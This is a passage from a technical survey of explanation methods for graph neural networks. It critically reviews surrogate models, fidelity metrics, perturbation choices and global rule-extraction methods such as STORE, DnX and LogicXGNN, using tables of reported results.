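The first two terms are average distances, and the last discourages weights that are far from uniform. Suppose $G$ contains motif A. The nodes of A have no close counterparts in negative graphs, so lowering their weight reduces the first distance. They have close counterparts in other graphs with A, so lowering their weight increases the second distance, which the formula subtracts. The nodes that end with low weights are the explanation.

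To test CoGE, Faber and colleagues attached either cycles or cliques to random trees and trained a GCN to tell the two kinds of graph apart, which it did with 99% accuracy. They then measured the share of cycle and clique edges that each explainer ranked at the top.

| Method | Cycles | Cliques |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| Occlusion (removing a node's edges) | 0.39 | 0.86 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.43 | 0.73 |
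| CoGE | 0.78 | 0.99 |

In these graphs, deleting an edge disconnects the graph exactly when the edge lies outside the planted patterns, which makes the dataset especially hard for methods that delete edges. But the results for cycles may also be poor because the network detects cliques and predicts "cycle" by default. In that case, an explainer that does not point to the cycle is right. CoGE would still find the cycle because, like GraphLIME, it finds associations rather than effects. It compares node embeddings without checking whether the final layer uses the difference.

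Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) object in *Towards Comprehensive and Prerequisite-Free Explainer for Graph Neural Networks* that staying close to the training data makes explanations worse when the graph to be explained is unusual. Their method, OPEN, groups the training graphs by similar structure, learns from subgraphs sampled in each group, and mixes groups to create unfamiliar graphs.

They are right that the data distribution is not always the relevant one. If a chemist runs a network on a new kind of molecule, the explanation needs to cover the network's behaviour on such molecules. This is a reason to probe graphs similar to the new molecule, but it does not justify trusting the network's output on whatever fragment remains after a deletion.

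### STORE: training a surrogate on weighted graphs

In *Robust Surrogate Modeling*, Chen and colleagues instead adapt the network to the altered graphs. To measure how much soft edge weights matter, they first trained a GCN on ordinary BA-2Motifs graphs, then varied the weight of the motif edges and that of all other edges separately. Accuracy was high only when both weights were close to 1. In one example, setting the motif edges to 0.9 and the rest to 0.3 made the GCN misclassify a graph it had classified correctly. An explainer should produce this kind of mask, since it keeps the motif and reduces the weight of the background.

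Their method, STORE, trains its surrogate GNN on such graphs:

1. Train an explainer on the original network and select the highest-scoring 90% of edges in each training graph.
2. Make a copy of each graph with random edge weights, high for the selected edges and low for the others.
3. Train a surrogate on the original graphs and the weighted copies, using the correct class labels.
4. Train a new explainer on the surrogate, and repeat with the top 70% and then the top 50% of edges.

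The weights come from two normal distributions, truncated to lie between 0 and 1, whose means differ by $\Delta\mu$. Chen and colleagues choose the standard deviation so that a selected edge gets a lower weight than an unselected one only once in 1,000 draws:

$$\sigma = \frac{\Delta\mu}{\sqrt2\,\lvert\Phi^{-1}(0.001)\rvert} \approx \frac{\Delta\mu}{4.37}$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For $\Delta\mu = 0.5$, which worked best on two of three datasets, $\sigma$ is 0.11. The selected edges then have an average weight of about 0.75 and the others about 0.25.

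The experiments tested STORE with five explainers, each applied to a GCN. Two of these, MixupExplainer and ProxyExplainer, already place the explanation in a realistic background before running the network. The figures measure how well each explainer ranked the known motif's edges above the others. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Explainer | BA-2Motifs, without → with STORE | Mutagenicity (called MUTAG in the paper) | Benzene |
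|---|---|---|---|
| PGExplainer | 0.672 → 0.758 | 0.533 → 0.774 | 0.541 → 0.662 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.515 → 0.528 | 0.707 → 0.720 | 0.604 → 0.595 |
| MixupExplainer | 0.847 → 0.871 | 0.799 → 0.783 | 0.555 → 0.570 |
| ProxyExplainer | 0.729 → 0.812 | 0.614 → 0.615 | 0.584 → 0.615 |

Across all five explainers and five datasets, STORE improved 23 of 25 results each for GCNs and GINs. Many of the gains are small compared with the variation between runs. For example, PGExplainer's score on BA-2Motifs had a standard deviation of 0.326 over ten runs without STORE. But improvements in 46 of 50 comparisons are unlikely to be due to chance.

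### Whether STORE's explanations describe the original network

These scores measure agreement with known motifs, not faithfulness to the original network. One reason to doubt the faithfulness of STORE's surrogate is that it is trained on the correct labels, whereas LIME and RelEx fit their surrogates to the outputs of the network under study. When the original network misclassifies a graph, STORE's training pushes the surrogate away from the original.

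Training on the weighted copies also changes which edges the surrogate uses. On Mutagenicity, the original GCN remained accurate when the explanation edges had low weights and the background had high ones, so it could evidently classify many molecules from the background. Chen and colleagues suspect that it exploits spurious structures. After training with STORE, the surrogate was accurate over a wider range of weights, especially when little more than the explanation edges remained. They count this as an improvement, which it is if the aim is a better classifier. But the original network's use of the background partly explains its predictions, and the surrogate's explanation may leave that out.

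One of their control experiments supports this concern. They trained surrogates on copies whose edge weights were drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, regardless of importance. If surrogates only needed exposure to fractional edges, this should have helped, but PGExplainer scored slightly lower than it did without STORE on all three datasets tested, including 0.513 compared with 0.533 on Mutagenicity. The differences are well within the variation between runs, and uniform weights rarely produce a strong motif in a faint background. Still, the gain seems to depend on training the surrogate with weights that reflect which edges matter.

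Chen and colleagues reply with figures on how far the two networks agree on unweighted test graphs:

| | BA-2Motifs | Mutagenicity | Fluoride-Carbonyl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same prediction | 93.5% | 80.3% | 82.8% |
| Expected if their errors were independent | 87.0% | 65.5% | 62.6% |
| Overlap of the top-ranked edges | 89.7% | 76.8% | 84.4% |

The networks agree clearly more often than they would by chance, but on Mutagenicity they disagree on about one molecule in five. Because there are only two classes, exactly one network is right in each disagreement. Given their test accuracies, 0.771 for the original and 0.786 for the surrogate, the surrogate correctly classifies about 46% of the molecules that the original gets wrong. Someone who uses STORE to find out why the original network made a mistake will therefore often get an explanation from a network that did not make that mistake.

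The overlap between explanations is hard to judge without knowing what fraction of the edges each one selects. On average, two random selections of half the edges in a graph overlap by 50%, and two selections of 70% overlap by 70%.

In a theoretical argument, Chen and colleagues also assume that a two-class task has a unique explanation, a small subgraph of each graph that carries almost all the information about its label. They assume this explanation is stable, meaning that any larger graph containing it has the same explanation. They show that if the original network and the surrogate both have error rates close to the lowest possible, the two models almost surely share this explanation.

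The two-motif classifier violates both assumptions. A explains a graph that contains only A, and B explains a graph that contains only B. The stability assumption then requires a graph with both motifs to have A as its explanation and also B, which is a contradiction. Uniqueness fails because either motif is enough to determine the label of that graph. If A and B always occur together in the data, one network can learn to detect only A and another only B, and both will be perfectly accurate. The surrogate could then give B as the explanation for the network that uses only A.

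Zheng and colleagues, who introduced the stability condition, state that it holds for the known explanations in MUTAG. But if a nitro group explains one mutagenic molecule and an amino group explains another, a molecule that contains both groups leads to the same contradiction.

The requirement of near-optimal accuracy is also hard to meet. The explanations in Fluoride-Carbonyl are fluorine atoms and carbonyl groups, which are visible in the graph, so the label should be almost perfectly predictable. But the two networks reached test accuracies of only 0.750 and 0.752.

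### Fidelity scores depend on the same outputs

Researchers who have no known motif to compare with usually evaluate an explanation by removing it or by keeping nothing else. Let $S$ be the explanation subgraph, $G\setminus S$ the rest of the graph, and $f(\cdot)_y$ the probability of the class $y$ that the network originally predicted. The two standard scores, averaged over many graphs, are

$$\text{Fid}_+ = f(G)_y - f(G\setminus S)_y, \qquad \text{Fid}_- = f(G)_y - f(S)_y$$

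A high fidelity+ suggests that the explanation is necessary, and a low fidelity− that it is sufficient. Some papers count changes in the predicted class instead of differences in probability. *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2022) gives a formula that combines the two into a characterisation score:

$$\frac{2\,\text{Fid}_+\,(1-\text{Fid}_-)}{\text{Fid}_+ + (1-\text{Fid}_-)}$$

Both scores run the network on altered graphs, just as the surrogate does. In the two-motif example, the correct explanation for a graph that contains both motifs is "A and B". Removing the motifs leaves the fragment, so fidelity+ is 0.76 if $u$ is −2, zero if $u$ is 2, and −0.12 if $u$ is 6. If the two motifs alone still get a logit of 2, fidelity− is zero, and the characterisation score is 0.86 when $u$ is −2 but zero when $u$ is 2, even though the explanation and the network's behaviour on real graphs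 are the same in both cases.

Fidelity+ can also be low for reasons unrelated to unfamiliar graphs. The explanation "A" scores zero for this graph because B remains after A is removed. A high fidelity+ can be an artefact, as with the edge outside the clique that Faber and colleagues found. An explainer that maximises fidelity+ may therefore select the deletions that make the network least reliable.

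Tai and colleagues found that fidelity− can depend heavily on the classifier. CAL, a network that masks its own input, changed 17.6% of its predictions on BA-2Motifs when given only the explanation. After they retrained its final classifier for ten epochs on the explanation graphs, without changing the explanations, the figure dropped to 1.5%. They conclude that a poor score can reflect a network that generalises badly to altered graphs rather than a bad explanation. But retraining changed the classifier, so the lower figure does not show that the explanations were faithful to the original one.

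Fidelity− can also overrate an explanation that keeps almost everything, because it will preserve almost every prediction. In another of Tai and colleagues' experiments, a network with attention had a fidelity− of only 0.37% on Mutagenicity, but its edges had an average importance of 0.89 out of 1.

### Making smaller changes

Zheng and colleagues' robust fidelity avoids drastic changes by removing only a random part of the explanation or of the background. Writing $E_\alpha$ for a random selection that includes each edge with probability $\alpha$, the scores become

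$$\text{Fid}_{\alpha_1,+} = f(G)_y - f\big(G\setminus E_{\alpha_1}(S)\big)_y, \qquad \text{Fid}_{\alpha_2,-} = f(G)_y - f\big(S\cup E_{\alpha_2}(G\setminus S)\big)_y$$

averaged over many random selections. The ordinary scores correspond to $\alpha_1 = 1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0$. With the usual settings of 0.1 and 0.9, the network runs on graphs that have lost only about a tenth of the edges in one part.

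Suppose motifs A and B have five edges each, and losing any edge destroys a motif. At $\alpha_1 = 0.1$, each motif breaks in 41% of samples and both break in 17%. If the network gives the usual −2 when both break, the robust fidelity+ of "A and B" is 0.13. This is much lower than 0.76, but $u$ hardly affects the score because the network almost never processes the fragment without any of the ten edges. Small explanations also score low because few samples break them. A two-edge nitro group loses at least one edge in only 19% of samples.

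Zheng and colleagues report that these scores agree better than the ordinary ones with comparisons against known explanations. When Chen and colleagues used them to evaluate STORE on Mutagenicity, PGExplainer's fidelity+ rose from 0.042 to 0.060 and its fidelity− fell from 0.063 to 0.041. Scores are comparable only between methods evaluated with the same $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$. A graph with one missing edge can still be unlike the graphs the model was trained on, for example if the edge was part of a benzene ring. The follow-up method *F-Fidelity* (2024) therefore adds a fine-tuning step before the evaluation.

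*AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs*, by Proszewska and Siddharth (2026), uses the same idea in a broader set of tests. To measure sufficiency, they sample subgraphs that contain the whole explanation and count how often the prediction stays the same. To measure necessity, they sample subgraphs that lack at least part of the explanation and count how often the prediction changes. In their review of earlier work, 14 of the 16 papers that measured sufficiency did not account for unfamiliar graphs.

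Their necessity test still penalises the correct explanation of a graph with two interchangeable motifs, A and B. A subgraph that lacks one node of A counts as lacking part of "A and B", but the prediction does not change because B is intact.

### Filling in a realistic background

ProxyExplainer completes the explanation with a plausible background before running the network. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Generating In-Distribution Proxy Graphs for Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, replace the output for the bare explanation $S$ with an average over generated graphs $\tilde G$, which they call proxy graphs:

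$$P(Y\mid S) \approx \mathbb{E}_{\tilde G\sim Q(\cdot\mid S)}\big[P(Y\mid\tilde G)\big]$$

One part of the generator $Q$ reconstructs the explanation, and the other produces a randomly varied version of the remaining graph. $Q$ is trained to produce proxy graphs whose edges match those of the original graph. The explainer learns to choose a small $S$ whose proxies still lead to the right prediction.

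The same idea could repair the four-mask fit. If every realistic completion of the fragment lacks both motifs, the average logit is −2 and the slopes are 2 again. But if the fragment contains a carbon chain that often occurs with A, so that half of the completions include A, the average logit is 0 and each slope is 1. The slopes then reflect both the network's response and a correlation in the data.

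The generator may also restore what the explanation left out. If $S$ is an irrelevant chain and A is in the rest of the graph, a generator trained to reproduce the original graph will tend to put A back. The prediction is then correct, and the chain is wrongly scored as a good explanation. A size penalty on $S$ does not prevent this, because it favours smaller explanations, which leave more of the graph for the generator to fill in.

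ProxyExplainer had mixed results in the tests that accompany STORE. Without STORE, it recovered known motifs better than PGExplainer on BA-2Motifs, Mutagenicity and Benzene, but worse on Alkane-Carbonyl (0.678 against 0.778) and Fluoride-Carbonyl (0.718 against 0.784). MixupExplainer, which just takes a background from another graph, did better than both on BA-2Motifs and Mutagenicity.

### Retraining the network

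Another solution is to retrain the network on the altered graphs so that they fall within its training distribution. *GInX-Eval* (Amara, El-Assady and Ying, 2023) removes a growing share of the top-ranked edges, from none to 90% in ten steps, and fine-tunes the network at each step. If accuracy falls quickly, the removed edges contained information that the network could not get elsewhere. Each fine-tuning run took between 24 and 291 seconds on average, depending on the dataset and the network. With ten steps and five random seeds, evaluating one explainer fully takes about 20 minutes to four hours.

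Retraining does not reliably show what the original network uses, because the retrained network can learn new rules. Suppose A and B always occur together, the original network uses only A, and an explainer correctly identifies A. After A is removed, the retrained network learns to use B and its accuracy does not fall, so the correct explanation looks wrong. The pattern of removed edges can also reveal the label. If the explainer removes six edges from houses and five from rings, the retrained network may learn to recognise the classes by what is missing.

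The Explanation-Generalization Score also uses retraining, but moves further from the original network. Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026), in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, train a new network with a penalty for responding to nodes that the explanation marks as irrelevant. They then test it on graphs that differ from its training data. For molecules, they might train on the lightest quarter of the dataset and test on heavier molecules. The score is the percentage improvement over a network trained without the explanation. For example, if balanced accuracy on the unfamiliar graphs rises from 0.60 to 0.66, the score is 10%.

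Their study of 11,200 models and eight explainers is designed to measure whether explanations identify the true causes of the labels, which is useful for scientific discovery, but it does not measure faithfulness. If the original network relies on a spurious background, a faithful explanation points to that background, and training a new network to rely on it will probably lower the score.

### Two meanings of removing an edge

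All deletion-based scores also depend on what happens to the remaining messages. Di Mauro and colleagues tested how much this matters by ranking each graph's edges twice, once by the effect of structurally deleting an edge and once by the effect of suppressing its messages. They then removed up to half of the edges in each order, using both methods, and measured the total drop in the logit.

For all nine GINs, the two methods of removing edges gave the same results to within 0.00001, as the theorem predicts. Among the other networks, 11 combinations of architecture and dataset were accurate enough to analyse. In nine of these, each ranking scored higher when the evaluation used the same removal method as the ranking. A benchmark can therefore favour an explainer only because both remove edges in the same way.

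An explainer and its evaluation can easily end up perturbing the graph in different ways by accident. The version of GNNExplainer in PyTorch Geometric scales the messages without changing the coefficients, whereas many evaluations delete the edges. When Di Mauro and colleagues kept GNNExplainer's rankings fixed and changed only the method of removal, the scores differed clearly in seven of the 11 combinations. For the GCN on BA-2Motifs, message suppression scored higher when they measured the drop in the logit, but structural deletion scored higher when they measured the drop in probability.

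The right kind of removal depends on the question. Structural deletion suits the question of what the network would predict if a bond did not exist, though it may produce an impossible molecule. Message suppression is better for asking how much the network uses the information passing along the bond, but it can produce internal values that never occurred in training. Di Mauro and colleagues recommend reporting which method was used and which output was measured, and trying both methods if the question does not settle the choice.

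## From local fits to claims about the whole model

People who read a few local explanations tend to generalize from them. Kamal, Vincent and colleagues warn in *Improving the quality of rule-based GNN explanations* that local surrogates can mislead for this reason, since a fit around one input may not hold elsewhere. Researchers have tried to justify general claims by collecting many local explanations, fitting one simple model to the whole network, and extracting rules about which motifs lead to which class.

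### Collecting local explanations

To decide which explanations a busy user should read, Huang and colleagues use submodular pick, a procedure that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced with LIME. GraphLIME first explains every candidate node. The results fill a table $W$, where $W_{ij}$ is the coefficient of feature $j$ for node $i$, or zero if the feature is not among that node's top $K$. Submodular pick then computes an importance $I_j$ for each feature and a coverage score $s(V)$ for a set of nodes $V$:

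$$I_j=\sqrt{\sum_i W_{ij}},\qquad s(V)=\sum_{j}\mathbb{1}\big[W_{ij}>0\text{ for some }i\in V\big]\,I_j$$

The score adds up the importance of every feature that appears in at least one of the chosen explanations, so a second explanation with the same features adds nothing. Finding the best set of nodes of a given size is too slow in general, so the procedure repeatedly adds the node that raises the score most. This guarantees at least 63% of the best possible score.

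With GraphLIME, $I_j$ can give too much weight to nodes in neighbourhoods where the predictions hardly differ. HSIC Lasso magnifies small differences between predictions, so these neighbourhoods can contribute as much to $I_j$ as ones where the predictions differ sharply.

Covering every important feature also does not show how the features combine. Very local fits, for example, measure the effect of removing one motif while keeping everything else. The table compares the two-motif classifier with two others that give the same logits for any graph with at most one motif.

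| Graph | Either motif is enough | Each motif adds 4 | Exactly one motif is required |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | logit 2, slope 4 for A | logit 2, slope 4 for A | logit 2, slope 4 for A |
| B only | logit 2, slope 4 for B | logit 2, slope 4 for B | logit 2, slope 4 for B |
| A and B | logit 2, slopes 0 and 0 | logit 6, slopes 4 and 4 | logit −2, slopes −4 and −4 |

For the two-motif classifier, submodular pick would choose one graph with only motif A and one with only motif B. Graphs with both motifs have empty explanations, so they add no coverage, yet they are the only graphs that distinguish the three classifiers.

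Averaging the slopes does not help either. If 45 of 100 positive graphs contain only A, 45 contain only B and 10 contain both, the average slope for A is 1.8. If 10 contain only A, 10 contain only B and 80 contain both, the average is 0.4, even though the network is the same. A does not have a slope of 1.8 or 0.4 in any of the graphs.

Some general claims do not depend on how features combine. For example, local explanations can support the claim that one network relies on noise more than another, because that claim is about counts. In Huang and colleagues' model-selection test, the simulated user counted noise features in explanations chosen by submodular pick. The two networks' test accuracies differed by more than five points, and the counts from GraphLIME pointed to the more accurate one.

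Submodular pick favours explanations with features it has not yet covered, so the counts do not estimate how often each network relies on noise. The test also defines the better network by its test accuracy, which a real user could look up. Explanations are most needed when the test data contain the same spurious pattern as the training data, because test accuracy then does not reveal the problem. Huang and colleagues leave explaining a whole class of nodes to future work.

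### Whether similar nodes get similar explanations

A few explanations can represent the rest only if similar nodes have similar explanations. Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Probing GNN Explainers*, call this property stability. They add a little noise to a node's features or rewire a few of its edges, without changing the prediction, and measure instability as the distance between the explanations before and after the change.

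They prove an upper bound on it for one explainer of each main type. For the plain gradient of the output $f$ with respect to the features $x_u$ of node $u$, the bound is

$$\|\nabla_{x_{u'}}f-\nabla_{x_u}f\|_p\le\gamma_3\,\|x_{u'}-x_u\|_p$$

where $u'$ is the perturbed node. Halving the perturbation halves the second factor. But $\gamma_3$ includes the norms of all the weight matrices multiplied together, so three layers with a norm of 5 contribute a factor of 125. GraphMASK, which learns the edges that each layer can do without, has a similar bound in terms of the change in the embeddings of an edge's two end nodes.

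For GraphLIME's coefficients $\beta_k$, the bound is

$$\|\beta'_k-\beta_k\|\le\gamma_2\,\mathrm{tr}\left(\Big(\frac{1}{e^\top W^{-1}e}\Big)^{-1}-I\right)$$

Here $W$ is a matrix built from the added noise, $e$ is a vector of ones, and $\gamma_2$ is the trace of the similarity matrix for the original graph and its predictions. (The first term inside the trace is a single number, so the subtraction makes sense only if that number multiplies the identity matrix $I$.) A large $\gamma_2$ allows large changes, and near-duplicate features can cause them. In the earlier example of two words with a dependence of 0.9, relevances of 0.50 and 0.45 gave the first word a coefficient of 0.40 and the second a coefficient of zero. Swapping the relevances changes each by only 0.05 but also swaps the coefficients.

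Agarwal and colleagues also measured instability, together with unfaithfulness, which is the average change in the network's output when it receives only the features or edges in the explanation. Lower is better for both. These are some of the results on Ogbn-arxiv, a large citation network:

| Explainer | Unfaithfulness | Instability |
|---|---|---|
| GraphLIME | 0.260 | 0.374 |
| PGM-Explainer | 0.413 | 0.270 |
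| GraphMASK | 0.586 | 0.125 |
| Random features | 0.529 | 0.375 |
| Random edges | 0.431 | 0.378 |

Each explanation kept the top 25% of features or edges. Two random selections of 25% differ on 37.5% of entries on average, so GraphLIME's explanations of almost identical nodes differed about as much as random ones. An explanation of one paper therefore gives little idea of what GraphLIME would return for another. GraphLIME was more stable on a graph of credit defaulters, at 0.225.

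An explainer that always returned the same features would be perfectly stable, so stability alone does not make an explanation good. GraphMASK has the lowest instability in the table but also the highest unfaithfulness. On most of the datasets, random edges had the lowest unfaithfulness, so this measure does not reliably separate good explanations from arbitrary ones.

### One linear model for the whole network

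A single surrogate for the whole network avoids having to combine local ones. Pereira, Nascimento and colleagues (2023), in *Distill n' Explain*, fit one for node classification. (Kakkad and colleagues list the method as DistilnExplain.) Their surrogate, simple graph convolution (SGC), is a GCN without the nonlinear function between layers. The weight matrices then collapse into one matrix $\Theta$:

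$$\hat Y=\text{softmax}(P^LX\Theta),\qquad P=\tilde D^{-\frac12}\tilde A\tilde D^{-\frac12}$$

The entry $(P^L)_{ij}$ is the weight with which node $j$'s features reach node $i$ after $L$ steps.

Distillation means training this surrogate $\Psi$ to reproduce the class probabilities of the original network $\Phi$. It minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, summed over all nodes and classes:

$$\sum_{i}\sum_{c}\hat Y^{\Phi}_{ic}\,\log\frac{\hat Y^{\Phi}_{ic}}{\hat Y^{\Psi}_{ic}}$$

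If the network assigns a node probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the surrogate assigns it 0.8 and 0.2, the node adds 0.037 to the loss. Distillation needs only the network's outputs on the original graph, not its weights or gradients.

In the surrogate, every node $j$ contributes a separate vector $c_j=(P^L)_{ij}X_j\Theta$ to the logits of node $i$. The method, called DnX for short, looks for a mask $\mathcal E$ over the nodes that preserves the total:

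$$\min_{\mathcal E}\ \Big\|\sum_j\mathcal E_jc_j-\sum_jc_j\Big\|_2^2\qquad\text{with } \mathcal E_j\ge0,\ \sum_j\mathcal E_j=1$$

The problem is convex, so gradient descent can find the global minimum. Without the condition that the weights add up to 1, keeping every node would be a perfect solution. But this condition can hide important nodes. Suppose there is only one logit, and two nodes contribute 2.0 and 1.9 to it. The target is 3.9, but no weighted average exceeds 2.0, so the best mask gives all the weight to the first node and none to the second.

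A faster version, FastDnX, skips the optimisation and scores node $j$ by the dot product of $c_j$ with the sum of all contributions. This score has its own weakness, because adding the same amount to every logit changes it but not the prediction. Suppose three nodes contribute (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, −1) to the logits of two classes. The total is (3, 0), and the scores are 6, 3 and 0. The second node raised both logits equally, so it had no effect on the probabilities, yet it scores higher than the third, which lowered the second class's logit. Subtracting each contribution's average over the classes first would give scores of 3, 0 and 1.5, in proportion to the nodes' effects on the difference between the logits.

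### What the results say about the original network

Pereira and colleagues tested both versions on synthetic graphs with known motifs. The results below are for a three-layer GCN. The second column shows how often the surrogate predicted the same class as the GCN, and the others show the percentage of motif nodes each method recovered.

| Dataset | Same class as the GCN | FastDnX | Best of three earlier explainers | $P^3$ alone |
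|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-House | 94.2 | 99.6 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| BA-Community | 86.6 | 95.4 | 92.2 | 98.1 |
| BA-Grids | 99.9 | 93.9 | 89.2 | 99.9 |
| Tree-Cycles | 97.7 | 87.3 | 94.1 | 95.9 |
| Tree-Grids | 98.0 | 85.0 | 86.8 | 90.4 |
| BA-Bottle | 98.5 | 99.8 | 98.2 | 99.9 |

The last column is a baseline that Pereira and colleagues added to test whether the benchmarks are too simple. It ranks nodes by their entries in $P^3$, without using the features or any trained network, and it beats every explainer on all six datasets. In most of these datasets, motif nodes and base nodes have almost entirely different numbers of neighbours, so any method sensitive to degree does well. Faber and colleagues had designed newer benchmarks to address such problems, but on two of them the same kind of baseline scored 93.0% and 99.6%, compared with 94.0% and 99.5% for FastDnX. High scores on these tests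 are therefore very weak evidence that an explanation describes the network.

The surrogate's results on BA-Community show the same thing. It disagreed with the GCN on about one node in seven but still recovered 95.4% of the motif nodes. Pereira and colleagues found that it mixed up the different kinds of motif node but separated motif nodes from base nodes, which was all the test required.

On the Bitcoin-Alpha trading network, which has no planted motifs, 95.8% of DnX's top three accounts were correct, compared with 81.5% for the best earlier method. This test allowed explanations to include accounts up to three steps away. Vu and Thai had considered only direct neighbours, and allowing three steps lowered PGM-Explainer's score from 87.3% to 67.0%.

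FastDnX's clearest advantage is speed. Distillation took less than a minute, and each explanation then requires only matrix products. On the Bitcoin datasets, FastDnX was more than 40,000 times faster than PGM-Explainer, even counting a share of the distillation time.

### The bound and the graphs it depends on

Pereira and colleagues also prove a bound that links the quality of the surrogate to the faithfulness of its explanations. Let $\mathcal K$ be a set of copies of node $u$'s neighbourhood $G_u$ with noise added to the features, and let $t(G',\mathcal E)$ be the result of applying the mask to a graph $G'$. The theorem states that

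$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal K|+1}\sum_{G'\in\mathcal K\cup\{G_u\}}\big\|\Phi(G')-\Phi(t(G',\mathcal E))\big\|_2\ \le\ \gamma\,\big\|\Delta P^L_u\big\|_2+2\alpha$$

The left side is the explanation's unfaithfulness to the original network. On the right, $\Delta P^L_u$ is the change that the mask makes to row $u$ of $P^L$, and $\gamma$ depends on the surrogate's weights and the features. This first term bounds the explanation's unfaithfulness to the surrogate. The distillation error $\alpha$ bounds the distance between the probabilities of $\Phi$ and $\Psi$.

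The proof splits the change in the network's output into three steps:

$$\Phi(G')-\Phi(t(G'))=\big[\Phi(G')-\Psi(G')\big]+\big[\Psi(G')-\Psi(t(G'))\big]+\big[\Psi(t(G'))-\Phi(t(G'))\big]$$

The middle bracket involves only the surrogate. The first bracket is at most $\alpha$ if the two networks agree to within $\alpha$ on every noisy copy, and the last bracket is at most $\alpha$ if they also agree to within $\alpha$ on every masked graph. With 50 noisy copies, this agreement has to hold on 102 graphs, or at least on average over each group of 51. Distillation fits the surrogate to only one of these graphs, the original neighbourhood.

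The agreement rates of 86.6% to 99.9% were measured on the observed graph, so they do not establish $\alpha$ for other graphs. They also compare predicted classes rather than the probabilities that $\alpha$ concerns. Masked graphs may be especially unlike the observed graph, because weights that add up to 1 across a neighbourhood of 20 nodes shrink the features to a twentieth of their size on average.

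Suppose the original network gives a masked graph a positive probability of 0.95 and the surrogate gives it 0.12. The distance between the two probability vectors is then $\sqrt2\cdot0.83=1.17$. Two such vectors are never more than $\sqrt2=1.41$ apart, so the theorem holds trivially whenever $\alpha$ is above 0.71. The theorem is correct as a conditional statement, but anyone who relies on it should measure how much the two networks disagree on the noisy and masked graphs.

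If the surrogate is accurate, its weights support general statements about the network, because $\Theta_{jc}$, the effect of feature $j$ on the logit of class $c$, is the same at every node. But a linear model cannot express alternatives. The equal-weight fit to the two-motif classifier, $-1+2z_A+2z_B$, is positive for graphs with A, B or both and negative for graphs with neither, so it always predicts the right class. However, it wrongly implies that a second motif makes the network more confident.

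Pereira and colleagues do not expect their methods to work well on whole-graph predictions, where linear networks do worse than modern GNNs.

### Rules over real subgraphs

*LOGICXGNN* (Geng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) extracts rules that can express alternatives. The rules are built from predicates, which are statements that are true or false of a graph. Each predicate specifies the shape of the neighbourhood that message passing can reach around a node and a pattern of high and low values in the node's final vector. The predicate is true of a graph if at least one node matches both.

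LogicXGNN trains a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no questions, to reproduce the network's predictions from the graph embeddings, and uses it to choose which positions of the vector matter. It then lists which predicates are true of each training graph and trains a second tree on that list. Each path through the second tree is a rule, such as "$p_1$ and not $p_3$", and a graph is assigned to a class if it satisfies any of that class's rules. Further trees translate the vector patterns into input features, such as the type of atom at the centre. Under the final rules in the paper's small example, a graph belongs to class 1 if some node has exactly two neighbours, and to class 0 otherwise.

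Geng and colleagues argue that earlier methods measured how well their rules matched the network before translating abstract concepts into subgraphs, so the score did not apply to the explanation people read. They instead compare the network's predictions with those of the final, translated rules. They weight the percentage of matches by class and count a graph as a mismatch if it satisfies no rule or the rules of several classes.

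GraphTrail, an earlier method, illustrates the problem on BBBP, a dataset of molecules. All the subgraphs in its rules were chemically invalid, so they matched nothing. It had rules for only one class and assigned any graph that matched no rule to the other class. Its fidelity was therefore exactly 50%, with 100% for one class and 0% for the other.

Lu, Mills and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Level GNN Explanations via Rule-to-Graph Readout for Logit Reconstruction*, set a harder target, which is to reproduce the logits as well as the predicted class. Their method, TreeX, keeps the network's message-passing layers and final classifier, and replaces the pooling step between them with rules:

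1. Group the node vectors within each graph, turn each group into a subgraph, and cluster these across the dataset into shared concepts.
2. For each class, learn rules that require several conditions at once. Each condition can list alternatives, and can require a concept to be absent.
3. Give each rule a vector that combines the vectors of its concepts, with a minus sign for absent ones.
4. Add up the vectors of the rules that apply to a graph, pass the sum through the original classifier, and adjust the rules' weights until the logits match the network's.

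The reconstructed logits are $\hat o=\phi\big((w\odot z)E\big)$, where $E$ contains the rule vectors, $z$ gives the degree to which each rule applies, $w$ contains the learned weights, and $\phi$ is the network's own classifier.

The table gives the percentage of test graphs for which the rules and the network predict the same class. GLGExplainer, the oldest of the four methods, learns formulas over clusters of local explanations, so any errors in those explanations carry over to its rules.

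| Dataset | GLGExplainer | GraphTrail | LogicXGNN | TreeX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAMultiShapes | 31.1 | 79.8 | 82.7 | 89.0 |
| Mutagenicity | 39.0 | 65.9 | 81.4 | 80.4 |
| NCI1 (molecules) | 9.6 | 60.0 | 73.8 | 74.2 |
| BBBP (molecules) | no rules | 50.0 | 85.3 | – |
| IMDB | 0.0 | 35.4 | 74.2 | – |

The differences between TreeX and LogicXGNN on the molecular datasets are well within the variation between runs. The comparison is slightly inexact, because Lu and colleagues took the other methods' figures from the LogicXGNN paper and treated class-weighted agreement as equivalent to their own unweighted percentage.

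Even the best rules differ from the network's predictions for about one molecule in five in Mutagenicity and one in four in NCI1. On three larger social-network datasets, LogicXGNN's rules match the network on 87.4% of Reddit graphs, but on only 65.0% for Github and 59.7% for Twitch, where guessing would give about 50%.

Geng and colleagues give the planted rule in BAMultiShapes as any two of a house, a wheel and a grid. LogicXGNN recovered part of this rule with a tree of depth 5 and all of it with a tree of depth 10. The rule is a more complex pattern of alternatives than the two-motif classifier's, and no single example graph could express it.

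For TreeX, Lu and colleagues also report how closely the probabilities match. The score is 100% minus half the summed absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities, and it ranges from 75.5% on NCI1 to 97.2% on BA-2Motifs. When they removed absences from the rules, the average error in the logits rose from 1.23 to 6.68 on Mutagenicity and from 2.30 to 9.57 on NCI1, but the probability score on Mutagenicity hardly changed, going from 79.3% to 80.2%. Large errors in the logits can leave probabilities near 0 or 1 almost unchanged, so matching probabilities is a weaker test than matching logits.

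### Rules for linear networks

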